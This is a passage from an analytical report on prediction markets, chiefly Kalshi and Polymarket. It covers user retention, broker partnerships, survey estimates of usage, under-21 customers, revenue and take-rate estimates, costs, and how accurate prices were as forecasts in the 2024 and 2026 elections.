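The effects of the football season and the midterms are harder to separate, because both fell in the autumn. Kalshi had 28 million web visits in October 2026, more than twice its March figure. People made 644 million trades across all prediction markets that month, 36% more than in September. Football probably accounts for more of the trading. TickFoundry's *The midterms are 3% of Polymarket* (2026) counted every trade on Polymarket's international exchange and found that election markets made up 3.4% of volume in the last month before the vote, compared with 77% in 2024. Total volume rose 23% over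 that last month, mostly because of sports.

People who only read the odds would not appear in those trades. Kalshi said the July launch of its midterms page, which combined prices with polling averages and campaign finance data, was one of the strongest in its history.

### How many stayed

Most of the people who used the apps during the 2024 election had stopped using them by the following summer. Between 6 November 2024 and mid-June 2025, daily users fell by about 92% on Kalshi's app and by 97% or more on Polymarket's. These figures exaggerate the decline because 6 November was the busiest day either app had ever had, and Polymarket's app was unavailable for part of June. Polymarket's monthly count of active traders fell by only about half between January and August 2025, but that count includes any wallets that people kept active in the hope of free tokens.

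By 30 June, with almost three weeks of the World Cup left, Kalshi's daily users were 36% above their 15 June level and Polymarket's were 12% above theirs, while the four sportsbooks had lost between 32% and 41% of theirs. The published evidence stops there, so it shows that people kept coming during the tournament but not whether they stayed afterwards. Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, acknowledged that volume was lower on days without matches and said that it had also dipped after earlier big events before something else pushed it higher.

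The Block's *Data & Insights* (2026) was more optimistic in March. It took sustained public interest in prediction markets as a sign that they were building a lasting user base instead of attracting "short-term tourists". But interest can stay high while individuals come and go, so only data that follow the same accounts over time can show whether users stay.

Pew Research Center comes closest to providing such data in *What we know about the typical Polymarket user* (2026). In early May 2026, it identified 16,836 accounts on the international exchange that had made the most recent trades on ten popular events. Of these, 11,989 (71%) were active between 7 May and 19 June. The return rate for all customers is probably lower, because someone who trades every day is far more likely to be among the most recent traders than someone who trades twice a year.

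The Bitget Wallet study found that average active days per user rose from 2.5 to 9.9 over the period it covered. Polymarket helped produce the study, and automated trading could account for some of the increase.

a16z, an investor in Kalshi, reports that the company's founders have said users who come for entertainment, crypto, politics or culture are more likely to keep trading than those who come for sports. If true, this is good news for anyone who wants forecasts on those subjects, but the claim came without figures.

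### Kalshi's brokers and Polymarket's late start

Kalshi reaches customers through its own app and website and through brokers. Besides Robinhood, the brokers include Coinbase, Interactive Brokers and Webull, according to Asplund. Since October 2025, Kalshi has reached customers in more than 140 countries. All customers trade in the same order book, so one abroad can correct a price that an American has pushed too high.

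Robinhood was by far the most important of these partners. The Event Horizon's *What Robinhood Said About Prediction Markets In Q3 Earnings* (2025) calculated that Robinhood's customers traded 2.5 billion event contracts in October 2025, equal to more than 55% of Kalshi's volume. Early that November, Fortune (2025) reported that Robinhood was unlikely to build its own exchange. Robinhood soon set one up with Susquehanna, called Rothera, and by the following summer it was sending its busiest World Cup contracts there instead of to Kalshi.

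Robinhood orders made up 17.5% of Kalshi's volume in the second quarter of 2026, down from nearly 50% a year earlier, according to figures from the data firm Artemis that 龙 reported in *预测市场独角兽Kalshi寻求400亿美元估值，世界杯豪赌推动营收翻倍*. Asplund put the share at 25%, possibly for a different period. The share fell further in the third quarter. Robinhood's customers traded $16.4 billion at face value on all exchanges that quarter, according to Gouker, which is less than 12% of Kalshi's $142 billion volume even if every order went to Kalshi.

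Kalshi's share of Robinhood's business explains only part of that decline. Robinhood's own volume grew about sevenfold between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, while Kalshi's grew about 30-fold. Kalshi was gaining business elsewhere much faster than through Robinhood, partly from combos.

Robinhood now plans to leave almost entirely. Its chief financial officer told analysts in October 2026 that the "vast majority" of its orders would go to Rothera and a venue owned by Crypto.com and OG.com by the end of the year or early in 2027. Robinhood received a 1% stake in Crypto.com and OG.com without paying cash and can earn up to 10%, depending on how much business they do together.

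Robinhood's chief executive, Vlad Tenev, said brokers might also prefer Rothera because many rival exchanges have their own apps, so a broker that sends them orders is helping a competitor for its customers. Kalshi and Polymarket US both have such apps. The move has a drawback for people who read prices as forecasts, because traders on the same question will be spread across more order books and each price will reflect fewer of them.

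Unlike Kalshi, Polymarket had hundreds of thousands of traders abroad, and an unknown number of Americans using virtual private networks, before it could legally serve the United States. Polymarket US did not end its waitlist until May 2026, a month before the World Cup. By then Kalshi had been signing up sports bettors for almost a year and a half, and Robinhood had been bringing it customers for most of that time.

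### What the typical trader does

Pew Research Center's study gives the best picture of ordinary trading on Polymarket's international exchange. Over the study's six weeks, the median account made 46 trades on 10 different days, with an average trade of $6.50. It spent a little over $600 and lost less than $2. About a quarter of the accounts made fewer than 10 trades, and 11% made at least 1,000. Kalshi doesn't release comparable data.

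The most active accounts, those with 1,000 trades or more, typically traded on 39 out of 42 days and lost about $140. A third lost more than $1,000, while 27% made more than $1,000. Frequent trading is therefore poor evidence that an account's owner is well informed, although this group probably includes both skilled firms and compulsive bettors.

The median account also placed about three-quarters of its trades on a single subject. Accounts that concentrated on politics made a median of 13 trades, compared with 69 for sports and 59 for crypto. Political prices may therefore depend on people who trade only occasionally, at least between elections.

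### What national surveys found

Surveys of Americans in 2026 give very different estimates of how many people use prediction markets, partly because they asked different questions:

- Gallup (2026) interviewed 2,201 adults by telephone in June and July. Two percent had bet on a "future non-athletic event" in an online prediction market in the past year. The share was 3% among men, close to zero among women and 4% among people aged 18 to 34.
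- SSRS's *How many Americans use prediction markets for sports* put the share who trade on sports at 5% in early 2026, and at 11% among men aged 18 to 34. Its poll reaches more than 24,000 people a year.
- In an Ipsos poll from the turn of March, 3% had used Kalshi in the past six months, 1% had used Polymarket and 6% had used DraftKings, according to FiftyPlusOne's *How Americans feel about prediction markets*. Another 42% had never heard of prediction markets.
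- Verasight's *Nearly nine in ten have never traded on event-contract platforms* (2026) surveyed 1,000 adults in March, and 88% had never traded. Five percent traded a few times a year, 4% at least once a month, 2% only for major events, and 1% at least weekly.
- In a survey of 2,000 people by Scripps News and Talker Research, 19% said they had placed bets on prediction markets, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans doubt prediction markets can stop insider trading*.

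The higher figures are hard to believe. The United States has roughly 270 million adults, so Verasight's results imply that about 13 million traded at least once a month in March. Two months later, Kalshi claimed 2 million monthly users, including people who only looked at prices. Brokers' customers can't plausibly account for the difference. When few people do something, a small number of careless survey answers can double the estimate. Some respondents may also have counted ordinary sports bets.

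Gallup's 2% is the most relevant figure for forecasting because its question excluded sports. It implies that about 5 million people traded over a year, nearly all of them men and most of them young. A market can produce a good price without a representative crowd, but that price doesn't measure public opinion.

The surveys are less informative about why people trade. Small stakes, a favourite subject and results close to break-even suggest that many do it for entertainment. The public as a whole is sceptical. In an April survey of 2,000 adults by Verasight, reported in *What Americans think about prediction markets* (2026), 44.8% said these markets do more harm than good, and 17.3% said they do more good than harm.

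### Customers aged 18 to 20

Sportsbooks in most states require customers to be at least 21, but Kalshi accepts them at 18 because it operates under federal derivatives rules. CNN estimated that Kalshi's youngest customers traded $5.4 billion in roughly the first eight months of 2026, including $3.9 billion on sports (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Young Kalshi users have traded an estimated $3.9B on sports*). Kalshi said they accounted for 3.14% of its volume. Earlier that year, Kalshi opposed a Connecticut bill to raise the minimum age to 21, and the bill failed.

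Both companies have since added their own limits. In September, Polymarket introduced deposit limits and addiction resources (Cohen, 2026, *Polymarket is facing calls for more regulation. It's introducing sportsbook-style safeguards*), though critics objected that the tools were voluntary. On 27 October, Kalshi announced a default deposit limit of $2,500 a month for customers aged 18 to 20, along with trading alerts and education. EconoTimes' *Kalshi Plans New Safeguards as CEO Says 21-Year Trading Age Is Acceptable* (2026) also reported that Mansour would accept a minimum age of 21. The $2,500 limit is high for 18-to-20-year-olds, given that the typical account in Pew's study spent about $600 in six weeks.

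New York sued in July to shut Kalshi down as an unlicensed gambling business. On 24 November a judge refused to do that but urged the company to restrict sports and culture bets for people under 21, and gave the two sides until 30 November to agree (Scannell, *New York judge urges Kalshi compromise on under-21 sports bets*, 2026). In early December the judge temporarily barred Kalshi from offering sports bets to New Yorkers under 21 (Scannell, *Judge orders Kalshi to block sports bets from users under 21*, 2026). An investigation had found that customers aged 18 to 20 in New York City lost nearly $9 million in 2026 (Slashdot, *Court Forces Kalshi To Stop Offering Underage Sports Gambling In New York*, 2026).

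*Judge orders Kalshi to stop allowing under-21 New Yorkers from sports bets* (Hughes, 2026) notes that the order doesn't apply to Polymarket or other prediction markets. New Yorkers under 21 can therefore bet on games at another exchange and still trade on elections or inflation at Kalshi.

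## Revenue, costs and the fee earned per dollar traded

Neither Kalshi nor Polymarket publishes accounts, so information about their revenue comes from company statements, leaks and outsiders' estimates. The best estimates are for Kalshi, because the trade publication InGame can apply the published fee formula to Kalshi's public record of trades. By that method, Kalshi earned $263.5 million in taker fees in 2025 and $380 million in fees in the first quarter of 2026. Before 2026, trading on Polymarket's international exchange was free, and the company earned almost nothing. In November 2026 it told CNBC that its annualised revenue had passed $1.8 billion, according to EconoTimes. Most revenue figures in news reports about either company are annualised, meaning that the revenue of a short recent period is scaled up to twelve months.

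### Revenue by date

Kalshi earned little from the 2024 presidential election because it charged no fees on those trades, as O'Boyle reported in *College Football Saturday Sets Record For Kalshi* (2025). Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, estimates in its profile *Kalshi* that annualised revenue was about $25 million at the end of 2024. Kalshi collected a little over $15 million in fees in the 90 days to late May 2025, according to InGame's *Kalshi’s Fee Revenue Was $15M Over Last 90 Days*. Then the football season began, and Kalshi earned more in the last week of December than in the first four months of the year.

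Published figures for Kalshi's 2025 revenue include $263.5 million and $735 million. O'Boyle (2026), in *Kalshi Fee Revenue In 2025 Was $263.5 Million*, calculated the lower figure from the year's trades. The higher figure comes from Sacra. Some Sacra articles call this revenue "in 2025", but its company profile describes it as annualised revenue at the end of the year. O'Boyle's figure for December is $63.5 million, which scales to about $748 million a year, so the two sources agree.

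O'Boyle's total is an estimate that leaves out maker fees, which Kalshi often cancelled out with rebates. It also applies the formula to orders from Robinhood's customers, although Kalshi reportedly gets a flat cent per contract on those. If Robinhood supplied half of the year's volume, using the flat rate for its orders would lower the total by about $17 million.

According to trade records, Kalshi's revenue in 2026 was $380 million for January to March (O'Boyle, 2026, *Kalshi’s True Betting Handle Obscured*) and $850 million for the year up to 24 June (O'Boyle, 2026, *Kalshi Volume Hits Another Record And Fees Top $10 Million Per Day*). For Polymarket, there are only annualised figures, such as the estimate for May in *Polymarket at $375M/year* (Asplund, 2026).

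Where the table gives an amount earned over less than a year, the annual rate is the daily average times 365. The other annual rates are as reported.

| Period | Company | Earned in the period | Annual rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | Kalshi | – | $25 million | Sacra |
| 90 days to late May 2025 | Kalshi | $15 million | $61 million | InGame |
| All of 2025 | Kalshi | $263.5 million | – | O'Boyle |
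| December 2025 | Kalshi | $63.5 million | $748 million | O'Boyle |
| January–March 2026 | Kalshi | $380 million | $1.5 billion | O'Boyle |
| 1 April–24 June 2026 | Kalshi | $470 million | $2.0 billion | O'Boyle |
| May 2026 | Kalshi | – | over $2 billion | 龙 |
| May 2026 | Polymarket | – | $375 million | Asplund |
| June 2026 | Polymarket | – | over $1 billion | EconoTimes |
| 11 June–19 July 2026 | Kalshi | $430.4 million | $4.0 billion | InGame |
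| July 2026 | Kalshi | – | over $4 billion | 龙 |
| End of October 2026 | Kalshi | – | $5 billion | Sacra |
| November 2026 | Polymarket | – | over $1.8 billion | EconoTimes |

The figures for May and July from 龙 come from unnamed people who spoke to the American news site The Information. The trade records fit them fairly well. The World Cup, from 11 June to 19 July, brought in fees at exactly the pace the leak gave for July. The leaked figure for May may be slightly high, because Kalshi's fees averaged $2.0 billion a year even over a period that included the first two weeks of the tournament.

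Polymarket's apparent jump in annualized revenue from $375 million to over $1 billion within a month is harder to believe, because its volume rose by only 39%, from $8.9 billion to $12.4 billion. The May figure is Asplund's estimate, while the June figure came from the company's side. US News's *Polymarket revenue crosses $1 billion annualized* attributes its confirmation to "a source familiar with the matter". Polymarket's higher sports fee and the extra sports bets during the World Cup may explain some of the jump, but the May estimate may also have been too low.

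### What annualising does

Kalshi's fees on its record Saturday, 19 September 2026, came to $18.2 million. That day is a poor basis for estimating annual fees, because most days of the year have no full programme of college football. Multiplying its fees by 365 gives $6.6 billion. *How much is Kalshi really worth?* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the research firm PitchBook, which published a study of Kalshi that month, doesn't expect the company to earn $6.4 billion a year until 2030.

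O'Boyle (2026) did the same calculation for 11 July in *Kalshi Has First $2 Billion Volume Day Saturday*. Two World Cup quarter-finals and a big UFC fight brought in $17.2 million that day, which scales to $6.28 billion a year, more than DraftKings earned in 2025. Two days later there were no World Cup matches, and Kalshi's volume was $778 million, little more than a third of Saturday's. Revenue over the whole tournament scales to $4.0 billion a year, and revenue over the first 175 days of 2026 to $1.8 billion. Someone writing in July could therefore have used the same trade records to support any of these three estimates of Kalshi's annual revenue.

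Annualising can also understate a growing company's revenue. Kalshi's pace in December 2025 implied about $750 million for 2026, but the company had earned more than that before the end of June. Something like $3 billion seems likely for the whole of 2026. If Kalshi kept up its World Cup average of $11 million a day for the 190 days after 24 June, it would add $2.1 billion to the $850 million it had already earned. That total would be eleven times its 2025 fees but far below the $5 billion that Sacra estimates for the end of October.

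Polymarket made both announcements at busy times, in June during the World Cup and in November during the football season, a week after the midterms. Trading was quieter in between. DefiLlama's *Are Prediction Markets Still Hot?* (2026) found that the international exchange's daily fees were 23.1% lower in August than in July. The $1.8 billion figure may also have become outdated quickly, because Polymarket cut many of the international exchange's fees ten days after the announcement. The effect of those cuts depends on how revenue is split between the two exchanges, which Polymarket hasn't made public.

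### Kalshi's take rate

A take rate is fee revenue divided by trading volume. On 19 September, Kalshi earned $18.2 million on $3.01 billion of volume at face value, a take rate of 0.60%. The next day it earned $17.6 million on $2.82 billion, or 0.62%, according to the figures Tupikova reports. A year earlier, on the first big college football Saturday of 2025, it earned $914,000 on $84.9 million, or 1.08%, nearly twice as much per dollar.

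Kalshi's fees hardly changed relative to the money that takers put up. The last column of this table uses InGame's count of that money. The volume for January to March is from The Block's series, and the figures for 5 September are from *Kalshi Has Best Volume Day But Pays Out Controversial Football Game* (Dorson, 2026).

| Period | Face value traded | Fees | Fees as a share of face value | Fees as a share of takers' stakes |
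|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of 2025 | $22.88 billion | $263.5 million | 1.15% | – |
| January–March 2026 | $33.0 billion | $380 million | 1.15% | 2.9% |
| 24 June 2026 | $1.7 billion | $13.5 million | 0.79% | about 2.7% |
| 11 July 2026 | $2.11 billion | $17.2 million | 0.82% | about 2.9% |
| 11 June–19 July 2026 | $53.53 billion | $430.4 million | 0.80% | – |
| 5 September 2026 | $2.29 billion | $14.5 million | 0.63% | 2.7% |
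| 19 September 2026 | $3.01 billion | $18.2 million | 0.60% | – |

Kalshi's take rate fell because combos bring in less per dollar traded, not because Kalshi cut its fees. During the World Cup, combos made up about half of Kalshi's volume, but they earned only $74.4 million in fees on $26.8 billion traded, or 0.28%. Ordinary contracts earned the other $356 million on a similar volume, or 1.33%, slightly more than Kalshi's average in 2025. Applying the 1.2% rate that analysts quoted in the spring to Kalshi's latest volume therefore greatly overstates its revenue. For October's $98.2 billion, that rate would give nearly $1.2 billion for the month, while Sacra's estimate for the end of October implies about $417 million, or 0.42%.

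Combos are very profitable for Kalshi relative to the amount staked. EconoTimes' *Kalshi Parlay Fees Estimated at $400 Million, Net Losses About $609 Million* (2026) puts fees at roughly $400 million on $7.1 billion staked since September 2025, or 5.6%. Buyers lost another $609 million to makers on the bets themselves, bringing their total losses to about 14 cents per dollar staked. On ordinary bets, by contrast, takers roughly broke even before fees in the first two weeks of the World Cup, according to O'Boyle. Their losses were almost entirely the $100 million or more they paid Kalshi in fees.

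### Why Polymarket earned less per dollar

In the spring of 2026, Asplund put Polymarket's take rate at about 0.3% and Kalshi's at about 1.2%. His figures for May give a smaller gap. Polymarket's revenue of $375 million a year is $31 million a month, or 0.35% of its $8.9 billion in volume. Kalshi's revenue of $2 billion a year is $167 million a month, or 1.0% of its $16.8 billion in volume. But the 1.2% fits Kalshi's trade records for the first quarter, so it's a reasonable starting point for explaining the difference.

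Polymarket's lower rates explain much of the 0.8-point gap in fees earned per dollar traded. By Asplund's count, about 40% of Polymarket's volume was in sports, 32% in politics and 20% in crypto. At the spring rates (0.03, 0.04 and 0.07 respectively, and 0.05 for the rest), its average rate was about 0.043, against 0.07 on Kalshi. If contracts on both had traded at similar prices, Polymarket would have earned 0.70%, or 61% of Kalshi's 1.15%. But Polymarket charged no fees on geopolitics markets, which most trackers count as politics. If those markets made up half of the political volume, Polymarket would have earned 0.60%. Lower rates and fee-free markets would then explain 0.45 to 0.55 points of the gap.

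Rebates may explain about another 0.1 points if Asplund's estimate is of revenue after rebates, because Polymarket was returning 15% to 25% of taker fees to makers. Rebates to takers began only on 28 May, too late to affect the gap. The remaining 0.1 to 0.2 points could come from low introductory fees on Polymarket US, which had a fifth of the company's volume, from prices further from 50 cents, or from an estimate that was too low. How volume is counted made little difference at this stage, since both companies' figures were at face value and combos were still a modest part of Kalshi's trading.

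By June, Polymarket's take rate had risen to about 0.67%. Asplund compares this with 1.2% for Kalshi's event contracts. Dividing Kalshi's estimated revenue by its full $30 billion of volume gives just under 1.0%, but excluding the $7 billion in fee-free perpetual futures raises the rate to almost 1.3%.

The gap that Asplund found in the spring has probably closed when measured at face value, but there isn't good evidence that Polymarket now earns more than Kalshi per dollar that customers stake. Polymarket's revenue figure of $1.8 billion a year is equivalent to $150 million a month. Polymarket US traded $14.77 billion in October and the international exchange probably traded about $4 billion, so the company's take rate would be about 0.8%, against 0.4% to 0.6% for Kalshi. That 0.8% looks too high. Polymarket's published rates are mostly lower than Kalshi's, so the difference would have to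 come from Kalshi's larger share of low-priced combos. But combos are common on Polymarket US too, and at a rate of 0.05 even a contract at 50 cents brings in only 1.25% of face value. Polymarket may have based the annual figure on a week that was busier than October, or counted its fees before paying rebates.

### Which subjects bring in the money

Sports brought in $234.6 million of Kalshi's taker fees in 2025, or 89%. Everything else came to less than $30 million, mostly from elections and the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions. In the first quarter of 2026, sports brought in $304.9 million out of $380 million, or 80%. If the other $75 million includes combos, the share unrelated to sports was smaller than the remaining 20%.

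People most often quote Kalshi's prices as forecasts for elections and interest rates, but these markets bring in little of its income. Sports fees pay for most of the exchange. This helps the forecasts as long as the sports business lasts, because Kalshi can list an inflation market that doesn't cover its own costs. But it also gives Kalshi little financial reason to make that market more accurate.

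### What listed companies report

Robinhood, DraftKings and Flutter, which owns FanDuel, are publicly traded and must file their results with regulators. Auditors fully examine only the annual accounts, but a false quarterly figure can still bring legal penalties, so these numbers are more reliable than leaked figures.

Robinhood earned $173 million from event contracts in the third quarter of 2026, on $16.4 billion of trading (Gouker, 2026, *What We Learned About Robinhood And Prediction Markets In Q3 Earnings*). That is 1.05 cents per $1 contract, almost exactly the 1-cent commission InGame had reported. Kalshi gets another cent from each contract it handles for Robinhood. This is about 1% of face value at any price, which is more than Kalshi earned on average in September. Kalshi therefore stands to lose a larger share of its revenue than of its volume when Robinhood takes its orders elsewhere,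 as it plans to.

Robinhood also reported that its joint exchange, Rothera, had annualised revenue of over $100 million in its first full quarter, or about $25 million for the quarter. Non-sports contracts rose to about 30% of trading by Robinhood's customers, from 15% in the second quarter.

Sportsbooks keep much more of each dollar staked. In the first quarter of 2026, DraftKings earned 7.7% of the money bet ($1.09 billion of $14.08 billion) and FanDuel earned 8.5% ($1.14 billion of $13.36 billion). Kalshi's takers put up $13.30 billion in the same months, almost as much as FanDuel's customers, and Kalshi earned 2.9% of it. The comparison isn't exact, because takers' money includes sales by people closing a bet early, and some casual bettors are makers. A sportsbook's revenue also includes customer losses that would go to makers on an exchange. FanDuel has begun to earn some of that money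 too, by acting as a maker for combos on another company's prediction market.

The crypto investment firm 1kx estimated that the whole industry earned more than $1.5 billion in fees in the third quarter, EconoTimes reports. If Kalshi was earning at an annual rate of $4 billion to $5 billion in those months and Polymarket at $1 billion to $1.8 billion, together they earned $1.25 billion to $1.7 billion in the quarter, which is at least consistent with 1kx's estimate.

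### Costs

Kalshi spent $300 million on operations in June 2026, mostly on marketing, according to The Information's sources. It bought a World Cup sponsorship after the tournament had started, with advertising in stadiums, on television and online, and ran a campaign with the actor Timothée Chalamet and the footballer Lionel Messi. Kalshi earned about $75 million in fees in the week to 24 June but much less in the days before the tournament, so its fees for the month probably came to less than $300 million. It therefore roughly broke even or made a loss in what was then its best month ever.

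At June's rate, spending would come to $3.6 billion a year, against annualised revenue of $4 billion, which leaves a thin profit. That calculation uses June's costs and July's revenue, and assumes that Kalshi would advertise all year as it did during the World Cup. Kalshi could probably cut its marketing sharply. PitchBook forecasts adjusted earnings of $3.7 billion in 2030, or 58% of revenue, which would require marketing to become a much smaller share of Kalshi's costs. A high margin is plausible for an exchange once it no longer has to spend so much to attract customers.

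None of these fee estimates include the results of Kalshi's in-house market maker, Kalshi Trading. Kalshi co-founder Luana Lopes Lara wrote in November 2025 that Kalshi Trading was "not profitable", O'Boyle reported, but she didn't specify whether she was counting salaries and other expenses.

No comparable figure is available for Polymarket's spending. PitchBook analyst Franco Granda told Roberts that the company spends considerably more than Kalshi on promotions to attract customers, but gave no amount. Its known commitments include exclusive partnerships with Major League Baseball and Major League Soccer, a deal on undisclosed terms with the basketball player LeBron James, and rebates and rewards for traders. The rebates alone could take a large part of its revenue.

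Kalshi offers the larger sign-up bonus. DeFi Rate's *Kalshi vs. Polymarket* lists $55 for new customers who trade $25 on Kalshi, and a $25 trading bonus for those who deposit $10 on Polymarket US. Kalshi earns an average of 2.7% to 2.9% of stakes, so a customer has to stake about $2,000 before the fees cover the $55. If new Kalshi customers spend about $600 in six weeks, like the typical account in Pew's study, they have to stay for several months before Kalshi recovers the bonus, not counting advertising costs.

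Companies that started later are also spending heavily. *DraftKings Stock Plunges 20%* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that DraftKings' shares fell by that much in early November as investors weighed its $700 million investment in prediction markets. In May, O'Boyle expected DraftKings' prediction market to take a few hundred million dollars in stakes per quarter. At a fee of 2 cents per contract and an average contract price of 50 cents, $300 million in stakes would bring in $12 million a quarter, which DraftKings would have to share with the exchange. Rivals willing to lose money on this scale make it harder for Kalshi and Polymarket to cut their own marketing.

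Neither Kalshi nor Polymarket is known to be profitable. A stock-market listing would require Kalshi to publish audited accounts, but early talks with banks pointed to a listing in late 2027 or 2028, according to a June report (李, 2026, *Kalshi年化营收突破20亿美元，较去年11月增长三倍，已与投行初步接洽IPO*). By then, the finance chief Kalshi had hired at the end of 2025 had left, and its chief of staff was filling in.

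## How accurate the prices are

Researchers test the prices as forecasts by comparing them with what happened. On both companies' exchanges, expensive contracts pay out far more often than cheap ones, so the prices are clearly informative. On American elections and economic data, they have been about as accurate as the best poll-based models and professional surveys, and sometimes more accurate. Nobody has shown that either company's prices are more accurate overall than the other's. The detailed studies of Polymarket cover only its international exchange, whose trades are public.

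### Two ways to score a forecast

The Brier score averages the squared gaps between price and outcome, so lower scores are better. Suppose an exchange lists ten contracts, five at 80 cents and five at 20 cents. Four of the first five pay out, and so does one of the others. Eight contracts went the expected way, each with a gap of 0.2, or 0.04 when squared. The other two each have a gap of 0.8, or 0.64 when squared. The squared gaps total 8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64 = 1.6, and dividing by ten gives a Brier score of 0.16.

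To draw a calibration curve, a researcher groups contracts by price and plots the share of each group that paid out. Here the 20-cent group paid out 20% of the time and the 80-cent group 80% of the time, so calibration is perfect. An exchange that priced all ten contracts at 50 cents would also be perfectly calibrated, because five of the ten paid out. But its Brier score would be 0.25, because its prices would not separate likely events from unlikely ones.

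Neither measure gives a fair comparison between exchanges that list different questions. If the first exchange added 90 contracts on near-impossible events at 1 cent each and all of them failed, its Brier score would drop from 0.16 to 0.016 with no improvement in its original ten forecasts. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) reports that in the last month of the 2024 campaign, Kalshi scored 0.185 on the national presidential race and 0.041 across 56 state and district presidential contests, most of which were never in doubt. Forecasting also gets easier as an event approaches, so a fair test needs the same questions on the same days.

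### The 2024 election, question by question

Crane and Strumpf compared the exchanges with the British betting exchange Betfair, bookmakers, and three poll-based models: FiveThirtyEight, *The Economist* and Nate Silver's Silver Bulletin. They averaged daily Brier scores from 7 October to 5 November 2024, soon after Kalshi was first allowed to list election contracts.

| Forecaster | President, national | All 56 state and district contests | 7 battleground states | 19 Senate races | 9 governor races | 24 House districts |
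|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi | 0.185 | 0.041 | 0.182 | 0.090 | 0.100 | 0.241 |
| Polymarket international | 0.166 | 0.040 | 0.167 | 0.090 | 0.108 | – |
| Betfair | 0.176 | – | 0.191 | – | – | – |
| Bookmakers | 0.179 | 0.047 | 0.195 | – | – | – |
| PredictIt | 0.219 | – | – | – | – | – |
| *The Economist* | 0.252 | 0.046 | 0.213 | 0.108 | – | – |
| FiveThirtyEight | 0.252 | 0.053 | 0.230 | 0.094 | – | 0.192 |
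| Silver Bulletin | 0.241 | – | – | – | – | – |

Polymarket did better than Kalshi on the presidency, both nationally and in the battleground states. They tied in the Senate races, and Kalshi did slightly better in the governor races. In the 16 House districts that both listed, Kalshi scored 0.223 and Polymarket 0.229.

The national result is weaker evidence than it looks because it depends on a single outcome. Polymarket's price for Trump averaged 59.5%, while the models gave him 50% to 51%. If Harris had won, Polymarket would have scored about 0.35 and the models about 0.26, putting the models ahead. The battleground states add little evidence, since Trump won all seven and polling errors tend to run in the same direction across states. The exchanges beat FiveThirtyEight by only 0.004 in the Senate races, which are a better test because each party won some of the close ones.

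Crane and Strumpf also tested whether a trader who followed one forecaster could have made money from another's errors. Each day, an imaginary trader who believes Polymarket's prices buys one contract on Kalshi, on whichever side is priced higher on Polymarket. Before fees, this trader made 73 cents per dollar staked on the national race and 49 cents in the battleground states. A trader who believed Kalshi's prices and bought on Polymarket lost 92 cents on the national race and 54 cents in the battleground states. But in the governor races, the trader who believed Kalshi made 23 cents per dollar, and the one who believed Polymarket lost 10 cents.

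Most of the presidential profit again comes from Trump's victory. Trump contracts were usually priced higher on Polymarket than on Kalshi, so the first trader kept buying them on Kalshi at about 57 cents and collected $1 for each. People who believed the poll-based models bought Harris contracts and lost at least 92 cents per dollar on the national race.

The exception was the House, where FiveThirtyEight beat Kalshi in 20 of the 24 districts for which Kalshi offered contracts. A trader who followed FiveThirtyEight's model would have made 58 cents per dollar. Kalshi opened those contracts six days before the election, and traders put only $236,000 into them in total. FiveThirtyEight also beat both exchanges on which party would control the House, scoring 0.233 against 0.261 for Polymarket and 0.264 for Kalshi (lower is better). Crane and Strumpf think thin trading was the cause, but they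 acknowledge that the sample is too small to rule out chance.

The economist Rajiv Sethi and colleagues compared Polymarket with forecasting models from early August to election day and found that some models beat it in less visible races. *Political prediction and the wisdom of crowds* (2025) discusses that comparison. Its author, who helped build *The Economist*'s model, thinks a colleague's alternative design would have scored better. So the markets' lead over the models depends partly on which models existed that year.

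### When two exchanges disagree

Joshua Clinton and TzuFeng Huang of Vanderbilt University reached a less favourable conclusion about the same election after analysing more than 2,500 political markets over the last five weeks of the campaign. Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets* quotes their finding that 93% of PredictIt's markets "correctly predicted outcomes better than chance", compared with 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket.

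In DL News' *Are Polymarket and Kalshi as reliable as they say?*, Kalshi spokesman Jack Such dismissed the researchers' method and argued that calibration is the true measure of accuracy. He has a point about the percentages, since well-calibrated 60-cent contracts should fail 40% of the time. But calibration alone can't show that a forecast is useful, and the researchers also used Brier scores.

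The three exchanges listed different markets, so the percentages can't be used to rank them. On the same questions and days, PredictIt was less accurate than Kalshi. Crane and Strumpf give scores of 0.219 and 0.185 for the national race, and 0.193 and 0.182 for Georgia and Wisconsin.

Clinton told DL News that he was more concerned about inconsistent prices than about accuracy, which wasn't really the point of the study. Similar contracts had persistently different prices on different exchanges, and their daily price changes were largely unrelated. In 58% of Polymarket's national presidential markets, a rise on one day tended to reverse the next. Contracts on a Democratic win by 6% to 7% and a Republican win by the same margin sometimes rose together, although only one of them could pay out. Clinton concluded that traders were reacting largely to each other instead of to political news.

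Crane and Strumpf, by contrast, found that Kalshi's and Polymarket's presidential prices tracked each other closely, with an average gap of 2.4 points. The two findings are compatible because prices can stay within a few points of each other for a month while most of their small daily moves are noise. Some reversals would also occur without overreaction, because one day's last trade was at the bid and the next day's at the ask. A one-point overnight move on one exchange is therefore poor evidence that a candidate's chances have changed.

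Traders copy prices from other exchanges, so agreement between exchanges isn't independent confirmation. In *Price Discovery Across Political Prediction Markets*, Aktuğ and Torul (2026) studied which of nine betting platforms' prices moved first in 2024. Polymarket and Betfair together had nearly 85% of the "information share", a measure of where lasting price changes begin. Crane and Strumpf say their data can't show whether Kalshi's traders worked out the price themselves or followed other exchanges.

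### The 2026 midterms

Published scores for the November 2026 midterms are less detailed. A *New York Times* analysis found that prediction markets did no better than election forecasts for most of the race, according to Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026). The markets did better near election day, when polls and forecasts had become stale. This is a reason to be cautious about the 2024 comparison, which covers only the final month.

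The day after the vote, Reuters judged prediction markets broadly favourably in *Prediction markets get Democratic win right, with a few surprises* (2026). Williams (2026), in *Prediction markets vs. polls*, found that markets mostly beat late polls at identifying the winners of several key races. But picking winners is a crude test, because polls estimate vote shares, not probabilities. A poll that shows a candidate one point ahead isn't necessarily wrong if that candidate loses.

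Lists of upsets are just as hard to interpret. Political Wire's *Prediction Markets Keep Whiffing On Elections* (2026) quotes the *Wall Street Journal*, which pointed to surprising results in Brazil, Serbia and Wisconsin before the midterms. If prices are well calibrated, one in ten 90-cent favourites should lose. Three upsets are evidence against the markets only if favourites lost more often than their prices implied.

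### What 70 cents has meant in each subject

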